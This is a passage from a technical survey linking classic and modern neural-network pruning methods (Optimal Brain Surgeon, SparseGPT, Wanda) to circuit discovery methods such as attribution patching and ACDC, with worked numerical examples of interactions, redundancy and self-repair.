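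| Trained weights | Score of each weight | Predicted cost of deleting both | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3.8 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |

With weights (1, 1), the unit adds two similar inputs, and the errors from the two deletions add up. With weights (1, −1), it subtracts one input from the other, so its output is nearly always small and the two errors mostly cancel. The single scores are exact and identical in both cases, but the increase in loss from deleting both weights differs by a factor of 19.

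*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which prunes weights to study why language models agree with their users, gives the same warning about its own first-order ranking. Two weights with small scores can have a large joint effect, and two with large scores can be partly redundant. Deleting only a small fraction of the weights limits the number of interaction terms but doesn't guarantee that they are small.

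### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork kept the whole Hessian and also let the surviving weights move. For each weight q, they asked which change δw to all the weights would bring w_q to zero at the lowest cost. That means minimising ½ δwᵀHδw under the constraint that the change to weight q equals −w_q. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier gives both the best adjustment and its cost:

δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × (column q of H⁻¹)

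L_q = w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq).

If the Hessian is diagonal, [H⁻¹]_qq is 1/h_qq, so the score becomes that of Optimal Brain Damage and the other weights stay unchanged. If the diagonal entries are also equal, the score ranks weights by magnitude. Hassibi and Stork therefore described both older methods as special cases of theirs, but their networks violated the assumptions behind those methods. In every problem they examined, many off-diagonal entries were comparable to the diagonal ones.

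Inverting a large Hessian directly takes a lot of computation, so Optimal Brain Surgeon builds the inverse up one training example at a time from the derivatives of the network's outputs. This requires dropping a part of the Hessian that is proportional to the remaining training error, which is close to zero in a well-trained network.

Hassibi and Stork's clearest test used a nine-weight network that computes XOR, so its output is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Starting from the same trained network, the three methods each chose a different weight to delete. Optimal Brain Surgeon also adjusted the remaining weights, and the resulting network solved XOR perfectly without retraining. When the weight was chosen by size or by Optimal Brain Damage, no amount of further gradient descent brought the error back to zero. When they trained the network from other starting points, Optimal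 Brain Surgeon picked a weight the network could do without every time, and the simpler methods did so only sometimes.

They called this deleting the "correct" weight. The choice is correct for an engineer, because the other eight weights can be adjusted to solve the problem. But the deleted weight may have contributed to the trained network's output before it was removed.

### What compensation does to an explanation

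For the two-weight unit with w = (1, 1), Optimal Brain Surgeon gives [H⁻¹]₁₁ = 2/0.76, or about 2.63. Deleting the first weight then increases the loss by 1/(2 × 2.63) = 0.19 instead of 1, because the method also raises the second weight from 1 to 1.9.

Before the deletion the unit computed x₁ + x₂, and afterwards it computes 1.9x₂. The adjustment has replaced x₁ with 0.9x₂, the best estimate of x₁ from x₂ alone. The estimate is good on ordinary inputs, but the unit no longer uses x₁. If x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 0, the original unit outputs 3 and the adjusted unit outputs 0. Someone who used the adjusted unit to explain the original would wrongly conclude that the original nearly doubled x₂ instead of adding x₁ and x₂.

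Deleting the first weight without compensation leaves a unit that outputs x₂. This unit has more than five times the error of the compensated one, but it is the better explanation because, although incomplete, it is right about the part it keeps. Compensation lowers the error by changing the computation that the researcher wanted to explain.

The score of 1 measures what the network loses when x₁ stops contributing and nothing else changes, while the score of 0.19 measures what it loses after the other weights are adjusted to compensate as fully as possible. The second score can be tiny even for a weight on which the network relies heavily, as long as another weight carries similar information.

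A list of single scores is still insufficient when the scores use the full Hessian. With w = (1, −1), deleting the first weight again raises the loss by 0.19, but this time the other weight shrinks from −1 to −0.1. Deleting the second weight as well then adds only 0.01, compared with 3.61 in the first case, a difference that shows up only if the second weight is rescored after the first is deleted.

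Pruned networks can outperform the originals. Hassibi and Stork began with a 5,546-weight version of NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce English text, and alternated pruning with retraining until 1,560 weights were left. The test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701. Since the pruned network made fewer errors, it must have given some different answers, so it can't be a fully faithful account even of the original's behaviour. But Hassibi, Stork and Wolff (1993), in *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, found that the retraining Optimal Brain Damage requires could make a network generalise worse, and suggested that it was putting noise back into the weights.

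### Curvature in models with billions of weights

The full Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Modern pruning methods avoid it by treating each weight matrix as a separate problem. Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, write the usual objective as

minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖²,

where W is the original matrix, Ŵ is the pruned one, and X holds the inputs that reach the matrix when the model reads a small sample of text. A matrix multiplication is linear, so this error is exactly quadratic in the weights. Apart from a constant factor, its Hessian is XXᵀ, which records how strongly each pair of inputs varies together, just as in the two-weight example.

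SparseGPT, a widely used method, applies the Optimal Brain Surgeon approach to this matrix and also adjusts the surviving weights. Wanda needs less computation because it keeps only the diagonal. It multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and doesn't adjust the surviving weights. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) show in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* that ranking by size, Wanda and SparseGPT use progressively better approximations to the same error, with an identity matrix, a diagonal matrix and the full matrix respectively. Hassibi and Stork had described the same progression in 1992. However, the error is now the change in one layer's output, and a small change in one layer may matter more to the final answer than a large one elsewhere.

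*The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) builds the matrix mostly from differences between activations instead of the activations themselves. This brings it closer to circuit discovery methods such as attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by a difference in activations, a′ − a.

Other methods keep the model's actual loss and approximate its curvature. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) assumes that the average gradient of a trained model is near zero and replaces each diagonal entry of the Hessian with the average squared gradient, known as the empirical Fisher. With this substitution, the Optimal Brain Damage score becomes half the average of (weight × gradient)². This is close to the score Molchanov and colleagues used in 2016, the average absolute value of activation × gradient. A score can therefore be called second-order even though it uses only first derivatives. *Less is MoE* (2026)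 notes that such scores agree with true curvature scores at an optimum and on the data the model was trained on, but diverge away from the optimum or on different data. The prompts for a single circuit task differ from the training data, so the substitution is hard to justify there.

Second-order methods still perform best in 2026 when the model isn't adapted after pruning. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026), LLaMA-3.1-8B had a retention score of 75.8 after SparseGPT removed 60% of its weights, and 62.5 after Wanda removed the same share. *ROSE* (Su and Wang, 2026) improved on SparseGPT by pruning the weights likely to cause the largest errors first, which helps only because the weights interact.

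Sophisticated importance scores lose some of their lead over simple ones once the surviving weights adapt. Wagner and colleagues pruned models of up to 72 billion parameters, then retrained one small region at a time to reproduce the original model's activations. For LLaMA-3-8B with half its weights removed by Wanda, this lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 9.14 to 7.68. After retraining, the gaps between sophisticated and simple scores shrank as models grew. They suspect that part of the sophisticated scores' apparent advantage came from compensating for the lack of retraining.

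SparseGPT both selects which weights to remove and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate, so its lead over Wanda doesn't show that using the full Hessian matrix improves selection. Circuit researchers can use the selection method but not the adjustment. Wanda's lead over ranking weights by size is clearer evidence of better selection, because neither method changes the surviving weights.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared Wanda with ranking weights by size, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a model's activations into more interpretable features. With 30% of the weights removed from Gemma 2, 79% of the original features had a close match in the pruned model under Wanda, against 21% under ranking by size. Even a diagonal approximation therefore seems to preserve much of a model's internal structure, although a surviving feature can still play a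 different role in later layers.

### A metric with a slope

Optimal Brain Damage can ignore the gradient because training has brought it to zero. But GPT-2 small was not trained to a minimum or maximum of the logit difference in the IOI task, and amplifying a name mover head would usually increase that difference further. The gradient therefore gives the first estimate of a component's importance, and curvature corrects it. Even the ordinary loss has a nonzero gradient when measured only on IOI prompts, because training balances the gradient over all the training text, not within each task.

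The curvature can't be negative at a minimum of the loss, so Optimal Brain Damage never predicts that a deletion will reduce the loss. For a logit difference, the curvature can have either sign, so correcting for it may raise or lower an estimate. The Optimal Brain Surgeon formula has no justification in this setting, because it gives the adjustment that returns the network as nearly as possible to a minimum, and a logit difference may not have one.

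Patches are also large, because a component's activation on another prompt can be far from its original value. A truncated Taylor series is most accurate for small changes, so the higher-order terms that Le Cun and colleagues could ignore for small weights may dominate for patches.

### Correcting attribution patching

Zhang and Wang applied the series to one component at a time. If patching changes the component's activation from a to a + δ, the true effect on the metric M is

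M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

The first term on the right is the attribution patching estimate. The second is the curvature along the direction of the patch, where the Hessian H includes the full response of the rest of the network. The remainder Φ is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ bounds how fast the Hessian changes along the path of the patch. Halving the patch therefore halves the first term, quarters the second and cuts the bound on the third to an eighth.

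The correction adds the second term to the estimate. It requires only the product Hδ, not the full matrix H. One backward pass gives the gradient, and a second pass through that calculation gives Hδ. Including the forward pass, the whole computation takes about three times as long as attribution patching.

The same quantity shows which estimates to distrust. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score,

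R̃ = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|),

which is the size of the correction relative to the estimate it corrects. Despite the name, a high value means that the estimate is unreliable. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of those it flagged were that far off. This is good enough for deciding where to spend more computation. On IOI in GPT-2, correcting only the flagged components, with a stricter threshold of 0.1, gave 97% of the improvement for 28% of the cost.

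For large patches, they split the change into K smaller steps and recomputed the slope and curvature at each step. The table gives the percentage error for the five most important heads, measured as before.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
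| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The five-step correction works very well for IOI in GPT-2 and Llama. The Llama result is particularly useful because applying integrated gradients to each head separately takes too much compute at that size. The correction barely helps on factual recall, and it is still unclear why.

In Pythia-410M the one-step correction more than doubled the error. To see how this can happen, suppose that moving an activation by t changes the metric by t/(1 + t), which rises quickly and then levels off. At t = 0 the slope is 1 and the second derivative is −2. For a patch of 0.1, the true change is 0.091, the first-order estimate is 0.1, and the corrected estimate is 0.09, which is much closer. For a patch of 3, the true change is 0.75, the first-order estimate is 3, and the corrected estimate is 3 − 9 = −6, which has the wrong sign and three times the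 error. Splitting the patch into three steps of 1 and correcting each one gives 0.20, which is still poor but better than either single-step estimate. Zhang and Wang likewise attribute the Pythia result to patches too large for a single step, and using three or more steps brought the error back down.

The reliability score can't distinguish these two situations, since a patch of 3 gets a high score whether or not the correction will help. Curvature at the starting point also doesn't help when a part is fully saturated. In the earlier example of M = min(a, 1), the curve is flat at a = 3, so the slope and curvature are both zero and the correction adds nothing.

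Attribution patching ranked head L4H11 27th, although its true effect of 0.765 ranks seventh. The head's reliability score was 1.32, far above the threshold. The one-step correction raised its estimated effect from 0.174 to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. A circuit of the top twenty heads would now include it, and all twenty would be correct. A circuit of the top ten would still omit it, and the corrected estimate is only a little over half the true effect.

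Zhang and Wang also used the corrected scores to select edges on a public benchmark for circuit discovery. In five of six combinations of model and task, the five-step scores gave better circuits than EAP and EAP-IG on both benchmark measures. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B. Both measures compare a circuit's performance with the full model's, so these are gains in behavioural faithfulness.

Measuring a few components exactly may improve single-component scores more than using curvature does. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a given prompt the estimates for many components err in the same direction. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of components and shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. It uses the remaining compute to patch the components with the largest estimates.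 On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. In the settings they tested, it also had lower error than the one-step and multi-step corrections and integrated gradients. They add that accurate scores for separate components don't imply that a circuit made from them will be faithful.

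### The terms between components

Zhang and Wang's correction restores the diagonal part of the series, which Optimal Brain Damage kept, but both omit the off-diagonal part. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that patching components i and j together adds a term δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, which their method doesn't compute. They defend the omission by correctly noting that circuit discovery tools use rankings of single components, which these terms don't affect. But a circuit results from removing many components at once, and then the terms do matter.

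Curvature is most useful for estimating these missing interaction terms. A researcher who doubts one head's score can patch that head and measure the effect, but patching heads one at a time can't reveal interactions. Testing every pair is manageable for GPT-2 small's 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, but its roughly 32,000 edges form more than 500 million pairs.

Heads in the same layer can interact even though each computes its output without reference to the others. They share inputs, and later layers and the loss combine their outputs, so the Hessian can have non-zero entries between them (*Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, 2026). In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) derive the corresponding term for two edges that enter the same component. If patching the edges changes the component's input by m₁ and m₂,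 the leading part of their interaction is m₁ᵀQm₂, where Q is the Hessian of the metric with respect to that input. They conclude that one cannot always split the importance of edges into independent scores.

Tan and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict which edges belong to a circuit, using small transformers whose circuits were known by construction. Letting the predictor pass information between connected edges raised its median score from 0.926 to 0.946, where 1 is perfect. The gain is small, perhaps because single-edge information was already nearly sufficient in these models. They caution that interactions may not be the only reason for the gain.

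*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) measured interactions between heads directly in GPT-2 small, by running all 1,024 combinations of keeping some of ten IOI circuit heads and replacing the others with their averages. When the other nine were replaced, restoring name mover head 9.9 changed the logit difference by −0.05, so it looked useless on its own. In the most favourable combination, restoring it added 0.53. This makes sense if a name mover needs the S-inhibition heads to steer it towards the right name.

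Head 4.11, the L4H11 of the previous example, also did almost nothing when restored alone (−0.02) but added 0.44 in its best combination. Zhang and Wang had ranked it the seventh most important head when they patched it in an otherwise intact model. The experiments differ in other ways too, but a head's importance clearly depends on which other heads are running. The two papers also disagree about what this head does, with Zhang and Wang describing it as detecting repeated tokens and Aghilar and colleagues as attending to the previous token.

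Some pairs of heads contributed more together than separately, and this effect was strongest between the induction heads and the S-inhibition heads. Other heads could substitute for each other, notably the duplicate-token and induction heads, which both help detect the repeated name. Pairwise scores can also miss interactions among larger groups. Aghilar and colleagues prove that when an output depends on whether an odd number of three random inputs are on, standard measures of pairwise interaction either give zero for every pair or misleadingly spread the three-way effect across the pairs.

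In the model made of parts A and B, a single off-diagonal entry of the Hessian accounts for everything the other scores missed. Gate α scales A's output and gate β scales B's. On the input x, A contributes αx and B contributes β(x − αx), so the total is x(α + β − αβ). With both gates at 1, the slope and the second derivative for each gate alone are zero, so the second-order correction leaves each part's individual score at 0. The mixed second derivative is −x. On the input 5, the predicted change from closing both gates is −5 × (−1) × (−1) = −5, which is exactly right, since the whole output is 5. But the Hessian is symmetric, so the entry for A with B equals the entry for B with A. The entry therefore shows that each part covers for the other, without showing that A is the one producing the output.

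## Removing parts all at once or step by step

An importance score describes a part of one particular network, and removing any other part produces a different network. Suppose a model's output is

M = max(a, b) + 0.3c,

and that a, b and c all equal 1 on the prompt of interest, so the output is 1.3. Setting a to zero leaves the output at 1.3, because b still supplies the maximum. The same goes for b. Setting c to zero lowers the output to 1. The three scores are therefore 0, 0 and 0.3, and all of them are exact.

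One-shot pruning scores every part once, then removes the lowest-scoring parts all at once. If it can keep only one part, it keeps c, and the output falls to 0.3. Iterative pruning removes a little, rescores what is left and repeats. It starts with a or b, which tie for the lowest score. If it removes a, the score of b rises from 0 to 1, because b is now the only part supplying the maximum, while c still scores 0.3. It then removes c, leaving b alone with an output of 1.

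Iterative pruning keeps 77% of the output here and one-shot pruning keeps 23%, but both results are wrong as descriptions of the model. The one-shot result omits both of the parts that produce most of the output. The iterative result includes b but doesn't show that a did the same thing, and it would have included a instead of b if the tie had been broken the other way.

Scoring parts one at a time can also make removable parts look vital. Reed and Marks (1999) warn in their textbook *Neural Smithing* that scores may stop being valid as soon as the first element is removed. Their extreme example is a pair of units whose effects cancel at the output. If one unit adds 5 and the other subtracts 5, deleting either one shifts the output by 5, so both look vital, yet deleting both changes nothing. Rescoring after each removal doesn't help, because neither unit ever scores low enough to be removed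 first. Detecting this would require testing the units as a pair or estimating their interaction from an off-diagonal entry of the Hessian.

An engineer would delete the cancelling pair, but the choice is harder for a circuit researcher, because the full model computes both values and they may not cancel on a different input.

### Rescoring and retraining

Many pruning experiments have found that several small cuts work better than one large one. Most of them also retrain the network after each cut, so the gain could come from the retraining or from recomputing the importance scores of the remaining parts. Circuit discovery normally doesn't retrain the network, so it can benefit only from recomputing the scores.

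Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, pruned AlexNet, an image-recognition network with 61 million weights. They could shrink it fivefold without losing accuracy by pruning once and then retraining, and ninefold, to 6.7 million weights, by alternating between pruning and retraining. Without retraining, they could remove only about half the weights before accuracy fell.

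The gain from fivefold to ninefold has to come from retraining. Han and colleagues ranked the weights in each layer by size, and deleting one weight doesn't change the size of the others, so without retraining, ten small cuts would leave the same weights as one large cut to the same layer sizes. The same applies to Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), which also removed the smallest weights but reset the remaining ones to their initial values before training them again. Frankle and Carbin found subnetworks less than 10–20% of the original size that could still be trained to full accuracy, and repeated pruning produced smaller ones than a single cut did.

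*One Shot vs. Iterative* (Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches with the same score, the same final size and retraining in both. One-shot pruning sometimes did better at removing a small share of the weights, at least in convolutional networks, while iterative pruning did better for large shares and for transformers. Most of these experiments again ranked weights by size, so they mainly compare ways of spreading out the retraining. Janusz and colleagues also recommend iterative pruning for scores based on second derivatives, which do change when other weights are removed. This is consistent with a benefit from recomputing the scores after each cut, although those networks were also retrained between cuts.

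*Neural expressiveness for beyond importance model compression* (2025) mostly uses one-shot pruning, which makes all the cuts before any retraining. It does so because this tests the score better, as retraining between cuts can't cover up a bad choice. The same reason matters for circuits. When the paper alternated pruning and retraining on an object-detection network, performance fell less.

The best evidence for rescoring by itself comes from untrained networks. Some methods that use gradients to prune a network before training can delete an entire layer by mistake. No signal can then pass through, so the network can't learn. This failure is called layer collapse, and a small example shows how it happens.

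A network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and one output, in which every weight and every input equals 1, outputs 100. If we score each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the output, each of the 100 first-layer weights scores 1, and each of the ten second-layer weights scores 10 because ten inputs flow through it. Both layers total 100, since everything that passes through one also passes through the other, but the first layer's total is spread over ten times as many weights. If we then keep only the ten highest-scoring weights, we keep the whole second layer and none of the first, and the output is 0.

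If we remove one weight at a time and rescore the rest after each removal, the totals of the two layers remain equal. As the first layer loses weights, its remaining weights therefore score higher relative to those in the second. The last weight left in any layer has a score equal to the layer's total, so no other weight can score above it. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) explains layer collapse with a conservation law of this kind. Its iterative method, SynFlow, avoids layer collapse and matched or beat earlier methods at removing up to 99.99% of the weights. SynFlow does not train the network between cuts, so its success comes from rescoring.

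A one-shot ranking of a language model's edges could fail in the same way. If many edges share a signal at one stage and only a few carry it at the next, a single cut-off may delete every edge at the stage with many, so the signal never reaches the later edges.

### ACDC as greedy pruning

ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, rescores without retraining. It works as follows:

1. Start with the full graph, and record every activation on a set of altered prompts.
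2. Begin at the output and work back towards the input, one component at a time.
3. Take an edge that enters the component, replace its signal with the recorded one, and measure how far the predictions of the partly pruned graph now diverge from the full model's.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it. Then go on to the next edge.

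This procedure is greedy, because ACDC bases each decision only on the immediate effect and never revisits it. The idea is old. Reed and Marks describe almost the same procedure as "brute-force" pruning, which sets a weight to zero, restores it if the error rises too much, and goes on to the next. Their more cautious version tests all the weights before every deletion and then deletes only the least important one. For GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, one sweep takes about 32,000 tests, while the cautious version could take around 512 million. Because ACDC uses the single sweep, it tests edges near the output in an almost intact model and edges near the input in a heavily pruned one, so the effects it measures aren't comparable with one another.

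The threshold limits the damage from each cut but not the total. A τ of 0.02 would allow a thousand cuts that each raise the divergence by 0.01, for a total increase of 10. The choice of τ also determines which mechanisms appear in the circuit. On IOI, a threshold of 0.0575 gave a circuit with nine heads, all of which Wang and colleagues had found by hand, but it included none of the heads that push against the right answer. Those appeared only when Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to about 0.004, which kept 443 edges and added many heads that aren't in the hand-found circuit. When they used the logit difference as the metric, the opposing heads didn't appear at any threshold, because removing them improves the score.

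The order of testing matters too. Within a layer, ACDC normally tries the higher-numbered heads first, although the numbers are arbitrary labels that shouldn't affect an explanation of the model. On induction, the task of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, Conmy and colleagues got better results by starting with the lower-numbered heads. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) likewise reports that the order significantly affects which circuit ACDC identifies.

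The max(a, b) example shows why. With τ at 0.1, ACDC removes whichever of a and b it tests first, then keeps the other and c. The resulting circuit outputs 1.3, which matches the original output exactly even though a part is missing. Conmy and colleagues found the same thing in a tiny transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate, a unit that switches on if either input is on. ACDC recovered only one of the heads. The one-shot head-ranking method recovered neither, because the gate's output is flat when both inputs are on, so the gradient is zero.

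Starting with a, b and c all at zero and restoring them one at a time reveals this kind of redundancy. Restoring either a or b alone raises the output to 1, so this test detects both. But restoration can miss parts that are needed together. If the output were min(a, b), restoring either part alone would do nothing, whereas removing either one would reduce the output to 0. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) therefore combines removal and restoration in versions of ACDC and of two other circuit discovery methods.

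ACDC does have one advantage over scoring parts separately, as the two-part model from the earlier sections shows. In that model, part A copies the input, and part B adds whatever A leaves missing. Let the input be 5 on the normal prompt and 2 on the altered one. Replacing the edge from B to the output changes nothing, because B outputs 0 on both prompts, so ACDC drops it. Replacing the edge from A to the output changes the answer from 5 to 2, because B still receives A's normal signal and doesn't compensate. ACDC therefore keeps this edge, and it also keeps the edge from the input to A. The resulting circuit is A alone, whichever edge ACDC tries first. It omits the spare but correctly shows which part produces the output.

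One-shot scores misrank edges in this model even when the scores are exact. If we replace only the edge from the input to A, A outputs 2, B supplies the missing 3, and the total is still 5. The edge scores 0 and ranks at the bottom, although A is useless without it. Its importance shows only after B is disconnected, and one-shot ranking never retests the edge.

ACDC's advantage over older pruning methods depended on the metric. Conmy and colleagues compared it with one-shot head ranking and with Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask. The figures below are areas under the ROC curve, roughly the chance that a method ranks an edge from the hand-found circuit above an edge outside it. Random guessing would give 0.5.

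| Task | Metric | ACDC | Head ranking | Subnetwork Probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.937 |
| Comparing years | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.806 |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 |
| Python documentation | Task's own | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.942 |
| Comparing years | Task's own | 0.461 | 0.706 | 0.812 |
| IOI | Task's own | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 |

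With KL divergence, ACDC performed best on all three tasks. With each task's own metric, it did worse than guessing on the year-comparison task and only slightly better than guessing on IOI, where the one-shot ranking performed best. A metric such as the logit difference rewards removing anything that works against the right answer. Some IOI circuits had a logit difference above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. Iteration can make this worse because the search applies the same flawed metric at every step.

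### One-shot edge ranking and hybrid methods

Edge attribution patching (EAP) makes all its cuts from a single set of scores, yet it beat ACDC on two of three tasks when Syed and colleagues measured overlap with hand-found circuits. But overlap doesn't show whether a circuit works. Cutting by rank can keep most of the right edges but remove one link in a chain, which barely affects the overlap but stops the circuit from working. ACDC is less likely to remove such a link because it tests each cut by running the partly pruned model.

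ACDC also patches each edge, whereas EAP estimates the effect of patching from gradients, so we can't isolate the contribution of rescoring by comparing the two methods.

Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most of the edges, then ACDC to search the rest. On the Python documentation task, this combination recovered the hand-found circuit better than EAP did alone.

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) introduces HAP, which first removes only some of the edges with EAP, then applies Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over all the remaining edges together. On IOI in GPT-2 small, with about 94% of the edges removed, HAP kept all four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, while EAP alone lost some of them.

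| Method | Logit difference | Runtime in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.13 | 4 |
| HAP | 3.42 | 1,579 |
| Edge Pruning | 3.48 | 2,921 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that S-inhibition heads score low individually because they work with other heads. This is plausible, since an S-inhibition head is useful only if there is a name mover for it to steer. But gradient error could also explain the low scores, because these heads act on the name movers' attention, and gradients tend to underestimate effects on attention that is already saturated. Patching the S-inhibition heads individually would help distinguish the two explanations. The experiment also covers only one task in one small model.

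*Accelerated Path Patching* (APP) uses pruning as a first filter to speed up path patching, a compute-intensive method that replaces the signal along a particular route between components and works backwards from the output. The pruning algorithm FLAP scores each head from its weights and activations, but *APP* found that it often deletes heads that respond only to the content of a particular task. *APP* therefore adds a contrastive version, which multiplies the weights by the difference between activations on normal and altered prompts, so a head that behaves identically on both kinds of prompt gets a score close to zero.

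This helped a lot, but the pruned networks were still much larger than circuits. For predicting gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small, path patching found a circuit of five heads. FLAP needed 87 heads to perform about as well, and the contrastive version needed 38, including all five. Some important heads behave the same on both kinds of prompt, so Accelerated Path Patching keeps every head that either version selects. This cuts the search space by 56% on average before path patching begins.

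On IOI in GPT-2 small, the method found 19 heads, 18 of which were among the 21 that path patching finds when it searches the whole model. It did worse in GPT-2 large, where the full search found 193 heads that recovered 93% of the logit difference and the accelerated search found 92 that recovered 68%. The filter had already removed nearly half of the 193, and the later search couldn't restore them. The filter therefore has to be lenient, because a careful later search can still remove its false positives.

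Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, try to correct the omissions by measuring interactions near the cut-off. They work with cross-layer transcoders, a kind of transcoder whose features can write to several later layers. If M is the amount of performance that a set of features recovers, the synergy of features b and c is

Syn(b, c) = M(b and c together) − M(b alone) − M(c alone).

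A positive synergy means that two features recover more together than the sum of what each recovers alone. Measuring every pair would take far too long, so the method first ranks features by a gradient-based score, then tests only those near the cut-off, each with eight partners from the features that will be kept regardless. It raises a feature's score if its typical synergy is positive, but ignores negative synergy so that redundancy doesn't lower the score. In the max(a, b) example, a and b have a synergy of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

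In Llama-3.2-1B, reranking kept a feature for words starting with J that the original ranking had dropped. This feature strengthens a later one that detects given names, which helps with a name like Jacob. On IOI, with 50 feature occurrences kept per prompt, reranking lowered the KL divergence from 1.33 to 1.22. The original ranking needed 75 occurrences to do as well, but at 200 reranking no longer had an advantage. Reranking is therefore useful when each feature has to be explained. However, the 50 occurrences recovered only 30% of the model's logit difference, up from 27%, so most of the behaviour was still missing.

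### Self-repair and backup heads

In the max(a, b) example, b equals 1 whether or not a is present. Transformers also contain redundancy in which removing one component can change what later components do, because they take its output as input. When those changes make up for some of the lost effect, researchers call it self-repair. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are the best-known example.

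Self-repair can happen without a dedicated backup, simply because transformers rescale the residual stream before using it. For example, if two heads write in perpendicular directions with strengths 3 and 4, their sum has length 5, and dividing by that length makes their contributions 0.6 and 0.8. If both support the right answer equally well per unit, the total is 1.4. Removing the stronger head reduces the length to 3, so the weaker head's contribution grows from 0.6 to 1, even though its output before rescaling is unchanged. The total therefore drops by 0.4, half of what the removed head contributed.

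A later head that pushes against earlier predictions can hide importance too, because removing a name mover also removes the opposition it provoked.

Chen and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. When they replaced transcoder features individually, most replacements had no measurable effect, which they attributed to redundancy and compensation. On average, only about 255 features in Llama-3.2-1B and 185 in Gemma-2-2B had any effect, so ranking features by these measurements became close to random after the first 200 or so. On IOI in Llama, keeping 200 features instead of 50 lowered the KL divergence only from 1.26 to 1.22 with this ranking, compared with 1.33 to 0.85 with the gradient-based ranking. As with Michel and colleagues' attention heads, the gradient-based estimate gave a better ranking than the measurement it was meant to approximate.

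Iterative removal changes which network the importance scores apply to. One-shot scores are computed on the intact model, where a backup head may do very little. After the search removes the main head, rescoring measures importance in a damaged model, where the backup may be essential. The search then keeps the backup for a job it does only because the main head is gone. This suits an engineer, who will use the pruned network, but it can lead a circuit researcher to include the wrong head in the explanation because it scored highly.

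Cutting edges instead of whole heads reduces this risk. If ACDC replaces only the edge from a name mover to the output, the backup heads still receive the name mover's normal signal, so the cut doesn't trigger them to take over. This is also why ACDC got the two-part model right. But the rescaling before the output still happens, and edge cuts don't help when two heads do the same work at the same time. A greedy search then has to pick one, and Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that small differences in how common the prompts' tokens are can change which one it picks.

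### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

A better search could avoid some of these mistakes, but no practical algorithm is likely to find the smallest circuit in every case. Suppose each part of a model can handle certain prompts, and a circuit answers a prompt correctly if it contains at least one part that can handle it. Finding the smallest circuit that answers every prompt is then the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of it in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

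Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of the circuit-finding problem are intractable for simple feedforward networks, some even when an approximate answer would do. These are worst-case results, and circuits in real language models may be easier to find.

Greedy deletion can produce a circuit much larger than the smallest one. Suppose a network has one general part that handles all 100 prompts and 100 specialised parts that handle one each. If the sweep tests the general part first, it deletes that part, because the specialised parts still cover every prompt. It then has to keep all 100 specialised parts. In any other order, the sweep ends with the general part alone. Both circuits pass the minimality test of having no part that can be removed, although one is 100 times the size of the other.

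The smallest circuit is often the wrong goal. In the max(a, b) example, the smallest circuit that reproduces the full output of 1.3 contains c and only one of a and b, so even a perfect search for it would miss a part that the model uses.

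## What stands in for a removed part

Removing part of a network always means replacing its output with something else, because later layers still require a value in its place. The choice of replacement can determine whether the part looks important.

Suppose unit u outputs 5 on every prompt, and a later unit computes 2u + v − 10, where v varies with the prompt. The result is v. Setting u to 0 changes the result to v − 10, which could severely disrupt later computations even though u carries no information about the prompt. Setting u to its average, 5, changes nothing. An engineer could then delete u and, as Mozer and Smolensky suggested for such units, change the later unit's bias (its constant term) from −10 to 0.

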